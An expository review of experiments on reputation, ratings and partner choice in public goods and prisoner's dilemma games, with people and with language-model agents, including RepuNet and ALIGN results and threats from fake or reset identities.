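# Ratings and partner choice among AI agents that share resources: whether they sustain contribution, and how false ratings undo it

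## Shared resources, ratings and the choice of partners

Many resources last only if the people who use them give something up. Farmers along an irrigation canal have to clear it, and fishers have to leave enough fish to breed. Everyone does well if everyone contributes, whether by putting something in or by taking less out, but each user does even better by not contributing while the others do. Someone who takes a share without contributing is a free-rider, and a resource with enough free-riders shrinks or runs out.

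People limit free-riding partly by telling each other who does it and partly by avoiding those people. Farmers remember who stayed at home when the canal needed clearing, and eBay buyers rate sellers and avoid the ones with bad ratings.

AI agents now run into the same problem. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a team of agents a shared daily credit for an online service. The agents call the service freely for their own tasks, and the credit runs out well before it resets. Every agent then stalls, including those that used the service sparingly.

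One organisation controls all the agents in that example and could simply set quotas. The problem is harder when agents that share a resource have different principals (the people or organisations that control them), because a principal that tells its agents to hold back loses out to principals that do not.

Agents could instead rate one another, as buyers and sellers do, and refuse to deal with those that have bad ratings. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the beginnings of such a system, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that sets up public registries of agents' identities and reputations. It is much less clear whether ratings would keep agents contributing, because an AI agent is far easier than a person to copy, impersonate or restart under a new name.

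### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. Each player starts with some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whatever each of them put in. Player *i* ends up with

$$\text{payoff}_i = e - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)$$

where *e* is the endowment each player starts with, *c* is a player's contribution, *m* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players.

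In *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) put students in Nottingham in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. With these stakes, every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the outcomes would be as follows.

| Contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
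|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

All four players are better off when everyone contributes and gets 32 tokens than when no one does and each keeps 20. But a lone free-rider gets 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. A player who puts in 20 tokens gets only 8 of them back through the pot, and so loses 12 by contributing, whatever the others do. If the other three all contribute, the player gets 32 by contributing and 44 by not contributing. If none of them do, the player gets 8 or 20. The same 20 tokens bring the other three players 24 in total, so the group gains from a contribution that leaves the contributor worse off. To keep a selfish player contributing, an incentive has to be worth more than 12 tokens a round to that player.

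Individual and group interests conflict only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total. Above the number of players, contributors get back more than one token for each token they put in, so even a selfish player would contribute.

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of this game. Each player either cooperates (the counterpart of contributing) or defects (the counterpart of keeping the tokens). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

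The same problem arises when users withdraw from a common pool instead of contributing to it. Gächter and his co-authors also ran a version in which the 80 tokens start out in the pot and each player may withdraw up to 20. Every token left in the pot still pays 0.4 to each player, so leaving 20 tokens there has the same effect on everyone's payoff as contributing 20. Each player gets 32 if nobody withdraws anything and 20 if everybody withdraws the maximum. The fishery and the shared service credit are both withdrawal problems like this one.

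The arithmetic is identical, but people treat the two versions somewhat differently. When groups played only once, the students left an average of 23.8 tokens in the full pot but paid 32.6 into the empty one. Over 27 rounds with changing groups, the pot fell in both versions to about 5% of what it could have been. The students' stated attitudes help explain the decline. In the paying-in version, 64% said they were willing to give more when the others gave more, and 17% said they would give nothing whatever the others did. People who match others' contributions will cut back when grouped with people who give nothing.

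### Records, ratings and refusal

It is easy to confuse a record of what a player did, a rating someone else gave the player, and the power to refuse the player as a partner.

A record is a log of behaviour. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, give the example of an online server for the board game Go, which logs play directly. An auction site cannot directly log whether a parcel arrived in good order, so eBay asks buyers and sellers to comment on each other. Each comment is a rating, meaning one party's recorded judgement of another. People can withhold ratings or make them up, unlike entries in a log that the system keeps itself. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because they feared getting some in return.

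A score that a formula computes from a log is still a record in this sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In one experiment in *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, a model sees the other player's recent moves and a public score, which goes up by one for each cooperative move and down by one for each defection.

Bare logs leave out the reasons for an agent's actions. In a short log, an agent that refuses to help a known free-rider looks exactly like a free-rider. Tewolde's team therefore compared a version in which players saw only their partner's last few rounds with one in which they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A rater who witnessed the refusal can take the reason into account, provided the rater is honest and competent.

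Reputation is broader than a record or rating. It is what others believe about an agent, whether from its past behaviour, its ratings or gossip (one agent telling others how a third behaved). Gatta and colleagues split reputation into a level and a maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind the level. For example, a perfect score from three customers is less mature than the same score from three thousand, so it should attract less business.

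Partner choice is the freedom to accept, refuse or leave partners, and it can operate without ratings. Friedman and Resnick discuss economic models in which either partner can leave at any time and then meets a stranger who knows nothing of what happened. Cooperation can survive in these models as long as starting over leaves a player worse off, for instance because new partners begin with low stakes and raise them slowly as they come to trust each other.

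Ratings can also work without partner choice. In the donation game, one of two randomly paired players can give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. In the model used in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), everyone else watches and marks the donor as good or bad. Players cannot leave their partners, but when some help only those marked good, a player marked bad for refusing to help is less likely to receive help later. Helping those who have a reputation for helping others is called indirect reciprocity.

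Many real arrangements combine ratings with partner choice. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents write a short judgement of each partner, attach a score between −1 and 1, pass on gossip, and then decide whether to keep or cut the link. When cooperation lasts in such a system, it takes further tests to find out whether the judgements or the cut links sustained it.

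This distinction matters in the public goods game. If a contributor responds to a free-rider by keeping back 20 tokens, each of the other three players loses 8, including the two who contributed. Withholding help works as a penalty only where it can affect one player alone, as in a donation game between rounds. Refusing a partner is more precise and can reverse the incentive to free-ride. If the three contributors can exclude the free-rider and run the pot among themselves, they get 32 tokens each instead of 24, and the free-rider is left with 20 instead of 44.

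However, expelling a defector can also hurt the members who remain. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) models groups whose members don't want the group to shrink. Their threat to expel a defector may therefore not be credible, but in the paper's model, ostracism can still promote cooperation.

### Who is behind the name

Ratings attach to a name, which may not reliably identify the agent behind it. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, Douceur distinguished an entity, which is the actual party, from its identity, which is all that others see of it.

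Sybil identities are multiple identities that look independent but belong to one principal. An identity reset means dropping an identity with a bad record to return under a new one, which removes the penalty for that record. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, call the habitual use of resets whitewashing. Spoofing is acting under someone else's identity.

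Cryptography deals with only part of this. If an agent's name derives from a cryptographic key, an impostor must steal the secret half of the key to use that name. But the same principal can easily generate a thousand keys and discard any of them. Douceur remarked that most earlier research on electronic identity had focused on making identities persistent and hard to forge, and had paid less attention to whether two identities belonged to different parties.

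An AI agent can also change while its name stays the same. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and in a separate step to a different host machine, with its identity, memory and task history intact. They do not claim that the agent behaves the same way after such a move. When a developer swaps in a new model, even with no intent to cheat, the old ratings still describe the old model. Zhao and Zhao also point out that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so one copy could keep earning good ratings while the other exploits them.

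An agent can also lose the instructions behind its name. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), which covered a single model family, found that agents that had lost their assigned persona went back to introducing themselves as Claude, while the conversation could otherwise continue normally. An agent's memory can likewise be replaced without anyone noticing. Names can also be transferred. Friedman and Resnick cite an economic model in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, who then enjoy a reputation they did not earn.

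How much this matters depends on the cost of faking, which is the least a manipulator must spend to obtain a given rating or rank without earning it. In the four-player game, a player who can fake a good rating for less than 12 tokens a round has no reason to earn it by contributing.

### Four views

The most hopeful view is that ratings work among AI agents as they do among people. Ren and colleagues argue from their simulations that agents will keep contributing if they can judge one another and drop bad partners.

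Others think that ratings have only a weak effect on AI agents. They can cite Tewolde and colleagues, who found that the language models they tested responded much less to information about a partner's past than to contracts that tied payments to each player's actions.

Another view is that ratings fail wherever agents can take new identities at will, however the agents respond. This view draws on Friedman and Resnick's argument about agents that discard one name for another, and on Douceur's argument about agents that use many names at once.

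On the remaining view, it is dangerous to let agents create identities freely, but ratings can still be made hard to fake. Reid and colleagues suggest binding every agent's identity to a principal that others can check, while Gatta and colleagues examine deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats.

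## The case from experiments with people: being chosen makes contribution pay

The four-player game shows how partner choice could make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose all four contribute and get 32 tokens a round, and the group permanently excludes anyone who free-rides. A cheat gets 44 tokens in the round of cheating, then plays alone and keeps only the 20-token endowment in every round after that. Cheating therefore gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in each later round, so it stops paying as soon as the player can expect at least one more round. If δ is the chance that another round follows the current one, contributing is at least as good as cheating when

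$$\frac{32}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out to δ ≥ 1/2.

That threshold applies only if the group excludes a free-rider quickly. If exclusion takes three rounds and the others keep contributing in the meantime, the free-rider gains the extra 12 tokens three times before losing anything. The chance of another round then has to be at least 0.79.

In a round that everyone knows to be the last, the threat is empty, and a selfish player takes the 44. The problem can also spread to earlier rounds. If all players are selfish and know this about each other, they will all free-ride in the last round whatever happened before, so nobody has a reason to contribute in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. On those assumptions, Kamei and Putterman predicted in *Play it Again* that nobody in their experiment would ever contribute, but people behaved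 very differently.

### Help for those who contribute

*Strategic investment in reputation* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2004) builds on the same researchers' finding, two years earlier, that people keep contributing in a public goods game if they also need one another's help in a different game. In that earlier experiment, 114 first-year students in Hamburg played in groups of six. In a public goods round, each student either put 2.50 marks into the pot or kept them, and the experimenters doubled the pot and split it six ways. In a helping round, a student could give up 2.50 marks so that another student received 4. A public screen showed how the person in need of help had behaved in every earlier round of both kinds. The pairings prevented students from repaying favours directly.

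Ten groups alternated the two kinds of round, and their contributions to the pot did not decline significantly over eight public goods rounds. Nine groups played all eight public goods rounds first, and their contributions fell, as usual. In the alternating groups, students refused significantly more often to help those who had just contributed nothing to the pot.

This is unsurprising given the payoffs. Free-riding saved only 1.67 marks, because 0.83 marks of every contribution came back to the contributor, whereas being refused help cost 4. Free-riding therefore lost money if it raised the chance of a refusal in the next helping round by more than about 42 percentage points, even without counting later rounds, when the bad record was still on the screen. The students who imposed this penalty by refusing to help saved money by doing so.

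All the groups finished with four public goods rounds. About half learned beforehand that no more helping rounds would follow, and their contributions fell. As far as the other groups knew, they might need help again, and their contributions held up.

### Choosing whom to play with

Players in the Hamburg experiment could withhold help but could not leave their group. *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005) let people change groups. Sixteen students at a time played 20 rounds in groups of four, and each dollar in the pot paid every member 0.4 dollars, as in the Nottingham game. After every third round, each player saw the average past contribution of each of the other 15 and could pay a small fee to rank them as future partners. The computer grouped the four people who had ranked each other most favourably, then did the same with those who remained.

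Players in fixed groups contributed an average of 3.8 out of 10 experimental dollars a round, while those who could regroup contributed 7.0. The groups formed in exact order of contribution, from the highest contributors in the first group to the lowest in the last. Another version kept the groups fixed but let players pay to reduce each other's earnings. This raised contributions just as much, to 7.1, but players earned only 12.9 dollars a round, compared with 14.1 under regrouping, because fines destroy money.

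Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let players drop and add partners one at a time. Nearly 800 volunteers took part (Harvard Gazette, 2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that groups averaged 20 people and that the experimenters began by linking a random fifth of all possible pairs. In each round, a player either gave up 50 points per partner, so that each partner received 100, or gave up nothing. After each round, there was a 0.8 chance of another.

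On a single link, two cooperators make 50 points each per round, while a defector makes 100 at a cooperator's expense and then nothing if the cooperator cuts the link. Cooperating and defecting again earn the same when the chance of another round is one half. The chance in the experiment was well above that, at least when links could change quickly. Cooperation stayed high when players could update their links frequently, as they cut off defectors and sought out cooperators.

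The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that selfish players often became isolated, and that people who had at first refused to give were twice as willing to cooperate after being excluded.

### Competing to be chosen

A player who faces only the threat of exclusion has to behave just well enough to avoid it. But when others can pick the best of several candidates, a player with a decent record may lose out to one with a better record. Giving more than one otherwise would in order to be chosen ahead of rivals is called competitive altruism.

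Kamei and Putterman describe an experiment by Arno Riedl and Aljaž Ule that separates the effect of this competition from the effect of simply being able to refuse a partner. Participants played 60 prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners and saw only each partner's most recent move. Some had to play with whomever they met, and others could decline. Cooperation dwindled in both cases, averaging around 10%, so the option to refuse did little good when no other partner was available. In another version, players met in threes and each could accept or reject two potential partners, and cooperation rose to over 50%.

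*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (2020) tested whether the prospect of being chosen is enough by itself to raise contributions. The experimenters analysed single public goods decisions made online by 1,132 people in the United States. Each person had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Some participants decided anonymously. Others knew that group members would see their decision and then choose partners for a new task, in which a chooser could give up 6 tokens so that the chosen partner received 18. The prospect of being chosen multiplied the odds of contributing by about 2.3. The effect appeared in groups of 4, 20 and 40, and did not differ significantly between them.

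In a group of four, contributing costs a player 12 tokens, so one gift of 18 more than makes up for it. In a group of 40, hardly anything comes back through the pot, so contributing costs 19.2 tokens, yet people still contributed. But the stakes were tiny, since tokens only bought chances at a two-dollar bonus, and 73% of all participants contributed, which is high for this kind of game. The result is better evidence that people respond to an audience of possible partners than that they would still do so if contributing cost them much more.

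### Whether generosity repaid its cost

Kamei and Putterman measured the return on a good record directly. They put 250 students at Brown University into sets of ten, and each set played four games of ten rounds. In every round the students ranked five possible partners, and the computer paired people who had ranked each other highly. Each pair then played a public goods game in which each player had 10 points. The researchers varied the multiplier and how much players saw of each other's past contributions. The table gives the average contribution per round.

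| Share of past contributions shown | Multiplier 1.3 | Multiplier 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 4.59 |
| A random half | 3.57 | 6.62 |
| All | 3.85 | 7.38 |

Showing players half of a partner's record instead of none made far more difference than showing all of it instead of half. But players who saw only a random half of the rounds still valued extra evidence, and preferred partners with more visible rounds, other things being equal.

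Players with good records attracted good partners, and the returns were large. With the multiplier at 1.7, each point contributed returns 0.85 points to each partner, so the contributor loses 0.15. The contributor breaks even if later partners give about 0.18 extra points in response. With full records, Kamei and Putterman estimate that a point contributed in round 1 brought in 1.9 extra points from later partners, and a point contributed in round 7 brought in 0.24. Both figures exceed 0.18, so a purely selfish player should have contributed for most of the game.

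At a multiplier of 1.3 the case is much weaker. A player who contributes a point loses 0.35 points, and later partners have to contribute 0.54 points more to make up for it. The estimated return fell from 1.5 points in round 1 to 0.52 by round 4. Contributions in these games fell quickly from the start, perhaps because players could not know the returns, which the researchers later worked out from everyone's data.

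Even without public records, a few pairs formed and stayed together for up to nine rounds, and long partnerships earned more than short ones. Causation probably runs both ways, since people keep good partners and also behave better towards partners they expect to keep. In *Cooperation in Partnerships*, a bonus for staying with the same partner raised cooperation, which Kamei and Putterman take as a sign that staying together causes some of the effect.

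People who give visibly do not always get back as much as they give. In another experiment by Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, students could give to UNICEF as well as to each other, and the researchers had secretly told one player in each group either always or never to give to UNICEF. The players told to donate received more help from the other students than those told not to, but it came to only about 0.33 marks for every mark they gave away. In a surprise election for a student delegate at the end, the donors won 8 votes and the non-donors won 3.

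### Last rounds and fresh starts

Reputation should stop mattering in a known last round, and contributions do drop then. In the regrouping experiment, the average fell by about 30%. But half the players in the groups of top contributors still put in everything, as did 43% in the next-best groups. Among players without a choice of group, almost 88% put in nothing. Page and colleagues conclude that most of their players were conditional cooperators, people who want to contribute as long as others do, while a minority only imitated them for the money.

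In a game with a known end, a selfish player has reason to build a good record only if some potential partners might reward it. The simplest reason to expect that reward is a belief that some of them really do like to cooperate. If that belief fades, cooperation can start to unravel backward from the last round.

Kamei and Putterman looked for signs of this by restarting the game three times. They wiped all records at each restart, but the players knew how the previous game had ended. When information was good and the multiplier high, players invested more in their records as the experiment went on, and contributions were significantly higher in the third and fourth games than in the first. When there were no records, contributions were lower in the third and fourth games than in the first.

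At the same time, players stopped contributing earlier in each successive game. With full records and the higher multiplier, about 58% of players still contributed something in the last round of the first game. By the last round of the fourth, about 10 to 20% did, depending on the version. Over the 40 rounds, learning that a good record raises earnings affected players more than learning that partners cheat at the end, but Kamei and Putterman do not rule out that more repetition would reverse this.

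### Is it the choice, or just the sorting?

Partner choice could raise contributions simply by bringing cooperative people together, without changing anyone's incentives. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on group formation and found no difference in cooperation between groups that people chose and groups that someone else sorted. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up with like-minded partners in the groups they chose. If partner choice works only by sorting people, it protects contributors but gives free-riders no reason to contribute more.

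Several of the experiments above are hard to explain that way. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, people contributed more before anyone had chosen anyone. In Hamburg, contributions fell when groups learned that no more helping rounds were coming, although the groups stayed the same. An average over 62 papers with different games and sorting methods could easily obscure an incentive that shows up when a single experiment changes only the prospect of being chosen. Still, the survey is a good reason not to attribute all of the rise in contributions that regrouping produced to choice.

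People also need the right to refuse partners. Kamei and Putterman argue that partner choice does less for cooperation where anyone may join any group, because free-riders can follow the contributors around. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) found something similar in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, where people played the prisoner's dilemma while moving around a grid. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges lost patience with being cheated. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation overall.

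Letting people opt out of a game, with no records kept, helps somewhat more. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski let 280 students take a small fixed payment instead of joining an anonymous public goods game. When many students opted out, groups became small enough for contributing to pay, and contributors became common until free-riders spread again. Contributors never disappeared, but they made up only about 30% of players over the last 30 rounds.

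### Partners with more to offer

People who can choose their partners may pick those with the most to give rather than those who give the largest share of what they have. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, studied this at Leiden University with 336 participants in groups of eight. Each participant started every round with either 75 or 25 units and had a personal multiplier of either 1.7 or 1.3. They played 24 rounds in pairs. In half of the groups the computer assigned partners, and in the other half participants ranked the four possible types of partner.

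Contributions declined over time with assigned partners but showed no clear decline with chosen ones, although this differed between participants recruited by the university and those from an online platform. But when participants could choose, those with high endowments and high multipliers paired with each other in 73% of rounds, and those with neither advantage were left to pair with one another. The most advantaged type received 52% of all earnings with partner choice and 34% with assigned partners, while the least advantaged type received 9% with choice and 20% without it. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.44 with choice and 0.24 without. Total earnings showed no credible difference.

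Participants in Leiden knew a potential partner's type but not what that individual had contributed before. Stallen and colleagues suspect that a record of past behaviour would let some poorer participants make up for their disadvantage, but they did not test this. Page's students all had the same endowment, so a high average contribution always meant giving up a lot. Where endowments differ, the amount a player contributes depends on wealth as well as generosity, so a poor player who gives everything can look less generous than a rich one who gives half.

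### True records and fixed names

Most of the records in these experiments showed only a list of yes and no decisions, an average, or the latest move, without explaining why someone had refused to give. Players still acted on these records, and contributions held up. People can therefore manage without the reasons for a refusal, though the experiments don't show how much players would have used them. Charging players for information may do more harm than keeping records simple, since *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation in networks where people choose their links.

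These players also did not rate each other in public. The software recorded and displayed every contribution correctly, so the evidence so far supports partner choice with accurate records rather than with ratings. A different problem arises in other experiments, where people could falsify what others saw.

The experimenters also made sure that every name belonged to one person. In Hamburg, each student sat behind a partition with one decision box, and the computer assigned pseudonyms that lasted the whole session. Nobody could play as two people, take over someone else's name, or escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Kamei and Putterman did give players fresh starts, but they gave them to everyone at once, so a free-rider could not get a clean record while other players kept their old ones.

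Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski came closest to relaxing these conditions in their 2004 experiment. They gave 120 students two pseudonyms each. The students used one in all the helping rounds and some of the public goods rounds, and everything they did under it appeared on the screen whenever they needed help. They used the other only in the remaining public goods rounds, where their decisions could not affect whether they later received help. The students knew which name applied in each round. They contributed to the pot under the name that their future helpers would see, and contributions declined as soon as the game switched to the other name.

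## The case that it carries over to AI agents

People in these experiments contributed more when a good record got them help or better partners. Knowing how language-model agents share a resource without ratings helps in judging whether ratings can also increase their contributions.

Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a fishing simulation, *Cooperate or Collapse*. Its agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a common stock, and they survive only as long as the stock does. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, the agents tended to overfish and soon ran out of fish. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) set out to check the original claim that only the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, kept the stock going to the end.

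*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation and largely confirmed the effect of model size. It also added reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

Some of the overfishing may have come from incompetence rather than selfishness. Another replication, *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026), found that explicit numerical guidance helped agents more than abstract ethical prompts did. An agent that misjudges how much fishing the stock can sustain will overfish even if others rate it badly, because a bad rating doesn't correct the miscalculation. Ratings are more likely to work on agents that understand the dilemma and free-ride anyway.

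### Judging partners and leaving them

Ren and colleagues designed their system, RepuNet, for agents of that kind. It combines ratings with partner choice more fully than the other language-model experiments described here. Twenty agents start with no links between them. After two interact, each goes through the following steps.

1. The agent writes a short judgement of its partner's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence, and grades the partner on a scale from very bad to very good. It also writes a judgement of itself, based on how it thinks others see it.
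2. It decides whether to form, keep or cut its link to the partner. It doesn't need the partner's consent to cut the link.
3. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and if so, picks a listener from its network.
4. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, considering the gossiper's own reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then updates its opinion and may cut its link to the agent under discussion. It cannot form a link with an agent it has never met.

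No formula combines the ratings. A language model makes every one of these decisions in response to a prompt.

Ren and colleagues tried the system in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. An agent whose cheating drives away all its cooperative partners gains 2 points once and then earns 2 fewer in every later round, so cheating again breaks even when the chance of another round is one half.

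The second scenario is closer to a real public good. The agents live in a hot region where heavy use of air conditioning causes power cuts, and each decides whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity. Everyone benefits from a steadier supply, but those who join put up with some discomfort. The agents talk in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.

In the third scenario, one agent proposes how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the proposer can then share it as agreed or keep more.

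The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini. Ren and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
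| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The difference between the first row and the last is large and appears with more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the system raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ratings clearly accounted for most of the cooperation. Without them, agents could still gossip, but they didn't form lasting opinions of each other from it. Cooperation without ratings also varied a lot between runs, especially in the investment scenario. Ren and colleagues write that it fell below 20%, but the figures in their table are higher.

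The agents also used the ratings to avoid free-riders. In the runs whose networks Ren and colleagues mapped, agents with good ratings formed dense clusters and those with bad ratings ended up isolated. Without the rating system, agents in the electricity scenario linked with more or less anyone. In the investment scenario, they first formed loose clusters, which fell apart as agents broke their agreements.

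Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points. About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, and the most discussed agents had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip and conclude that language-model agents prefer to share good news. But 85% of agents had joined the programme by the end of those runs, so even a neutral reporter would have had mostly good news to share.

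Gossip could matter more in a larger population. In a group of 20, an agent can learn about many of the others by meeting them. In a market of thousands, most partners would be strangers, so an agent would depend on what others told it about them.

### Did the altruists do it?

Ten of RepuNet's 20 agents had instructions to be altruistic. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma describes these ten as cooperative people who seek mutual benefit, and the other ten as people who tend to put their own gains first. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that such a design doesn't show whether self-interested agents can sustain cooperation among themselves.

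The results of the electricity scenario are evidence against part of this objection. An agent that others had cut off still had to decide whether to join, so isolating free-riders could not by itself raise the share of agents who joined. With the full system, 17 of the 20 agents (85%) joined, so at least seven of the ten self-interested agents must have joined. The altruists could not sustain the programme without ratings. With neither ratings nor gossip, only about four of the 20 agents joined, so at least six altruists must have stayed out.

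The altruists may still have been necessary to start cooperation. An agent gains a reason to earn a good rating once some partners reward good ratings, and the altruists may have been those partners from the first round. Ren and colleagues did not report a version in which all 20 agents were self-interested.

It is also unclear why the self-interested agents joined. An agent that stays out of the programme still gets the shared electricity, even if others cut links with it. It loses only company and good opinion, which earn no points in the scenario. Perhaps the models respond to reputation even when nothing material depends on it. Alternatively, the system prompts every agent to write about its own helpfulness after each conversation, and this could push it towards joining even if nobody else rated it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because removing the ratings also removed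 the self-assessments.

RepuNet shows that partner choice without ratings was not enough. It does not show whether ratings alone would have been enough, because no version kept the ratings while preventing agents from choosing partners.

### Gossip without a choice of partner

Zhu and colleagues tested that case with a system called ALIGN. Every prompt describes the agent as rational, far-sighted and concerned only with its own payoff.

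Their main experiment is a donation game with nine agents. In each round two agents meet, and one of them, the donor, can give up 1 unit so that the other receives 5. The game lasts 36 rounds, so every pair meets exactly once and no agent can return a favour or take revenge. Each agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times, so it gains 16 units if everyone always gives and nothing if no one does.

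Only the two agents in a meeting see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a message that everyone can read, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Donors cannot choose or refuse their partners, but they can read what others have written about a partner before deciding whether to give.

Zhu and colleagues worked out when a selfish agent should give. Suppose that an agent who refuses to help once never receives help again. Let *c* be the cost of giving, *b* the benefit of receiving, and γ the discount factor, which is the value of one unit in the agent's next round relative to one unit now. An agent alternates between giving and receiving, so one that gives can expect

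$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\gamma^3b-\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

while one that refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is worthwhile if γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is only 0.2, and the prompts set the discount factor at 0.99, so the experiment's conditions are very favourable to reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde's team used, the benefit is twice the cost, so the same formula would give a threshold of 0.5.

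Giving is rational only under two further conditions. The agents must not know when the game will end, because otherwise they would refuse to give in the last round, and therefore in every round before it. They also need information about what happened in other meetings. Without gossip, a refusal has no consequences, since the one agent who knows about it will never meet the donor again.

### When refusing is the right thing to do

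The strategy that Zhu and colleagues use to prove their result has a gap. Donors are supposed to help everyone except those whom a recipient has reported for refusing, and recipients to report truthfully what the donor did. But such a report, like a bare log, makes a donor who rightly refuses a free-rider look like a free-rider too. A far-sighted donor would rather give up 1 unit to help the free-rider than be reported for refusing, so the free-rider goes unpunished.

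*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) discusses the same weakness in image scoring, a rule that treats every gift as good and every refusal as bad. The solution is to take the reputations of both donor and recipient into account when judging an action, so that refusing a free-rider does not harm the refuser's reputation. Eight strategies that use such rules can sustain cooperation if γ exceeds *c*/*b* and agents nearly always know each other's reputations. The threshold from ALIGN therefore still applies, provided agents can tell from the messages whether a refusal was justified.

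ALIGN's written messages allow for this, since a recipient can explain the circumstances. Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even when they knew that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than with written messages. People in the laboratory cooperated with only lists of decisions to go on, but some language models seem to need the explanation.

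Agents also have less reason to gossip honestly than to give. In the proof, a recipient will never meet the donor again, so it does equally well whether its message is honest or false. Honest gossip can still be part of an equilibrium because the recipient gains nothing by lying.

### What the models did

The table shows how often donors gave. In the first two columns, the prompt told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds. In the third, they knew it would last exactly 36 rounds.

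| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the last four as chat models. Gossip raised cooperation in all eight, even without altruists or a choice of partners. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner gave every time gossip made giving worthwhile and never otherwise, as the theory says a selfish agent could.

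These results change how to interpret a public goods game that Piedrahita and colleagues ran in 2025. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) recounts that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less in that game than some conventional models. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models follow the incentives more closely, rather than that better reasoning makes agents more selfish. On this view, the models free-ride when that earns them more and contribute when contributing does. In further tests that support this explanation, agents generally gave more when the prompt raised the discount factor, and reasoning models responded most strongly.

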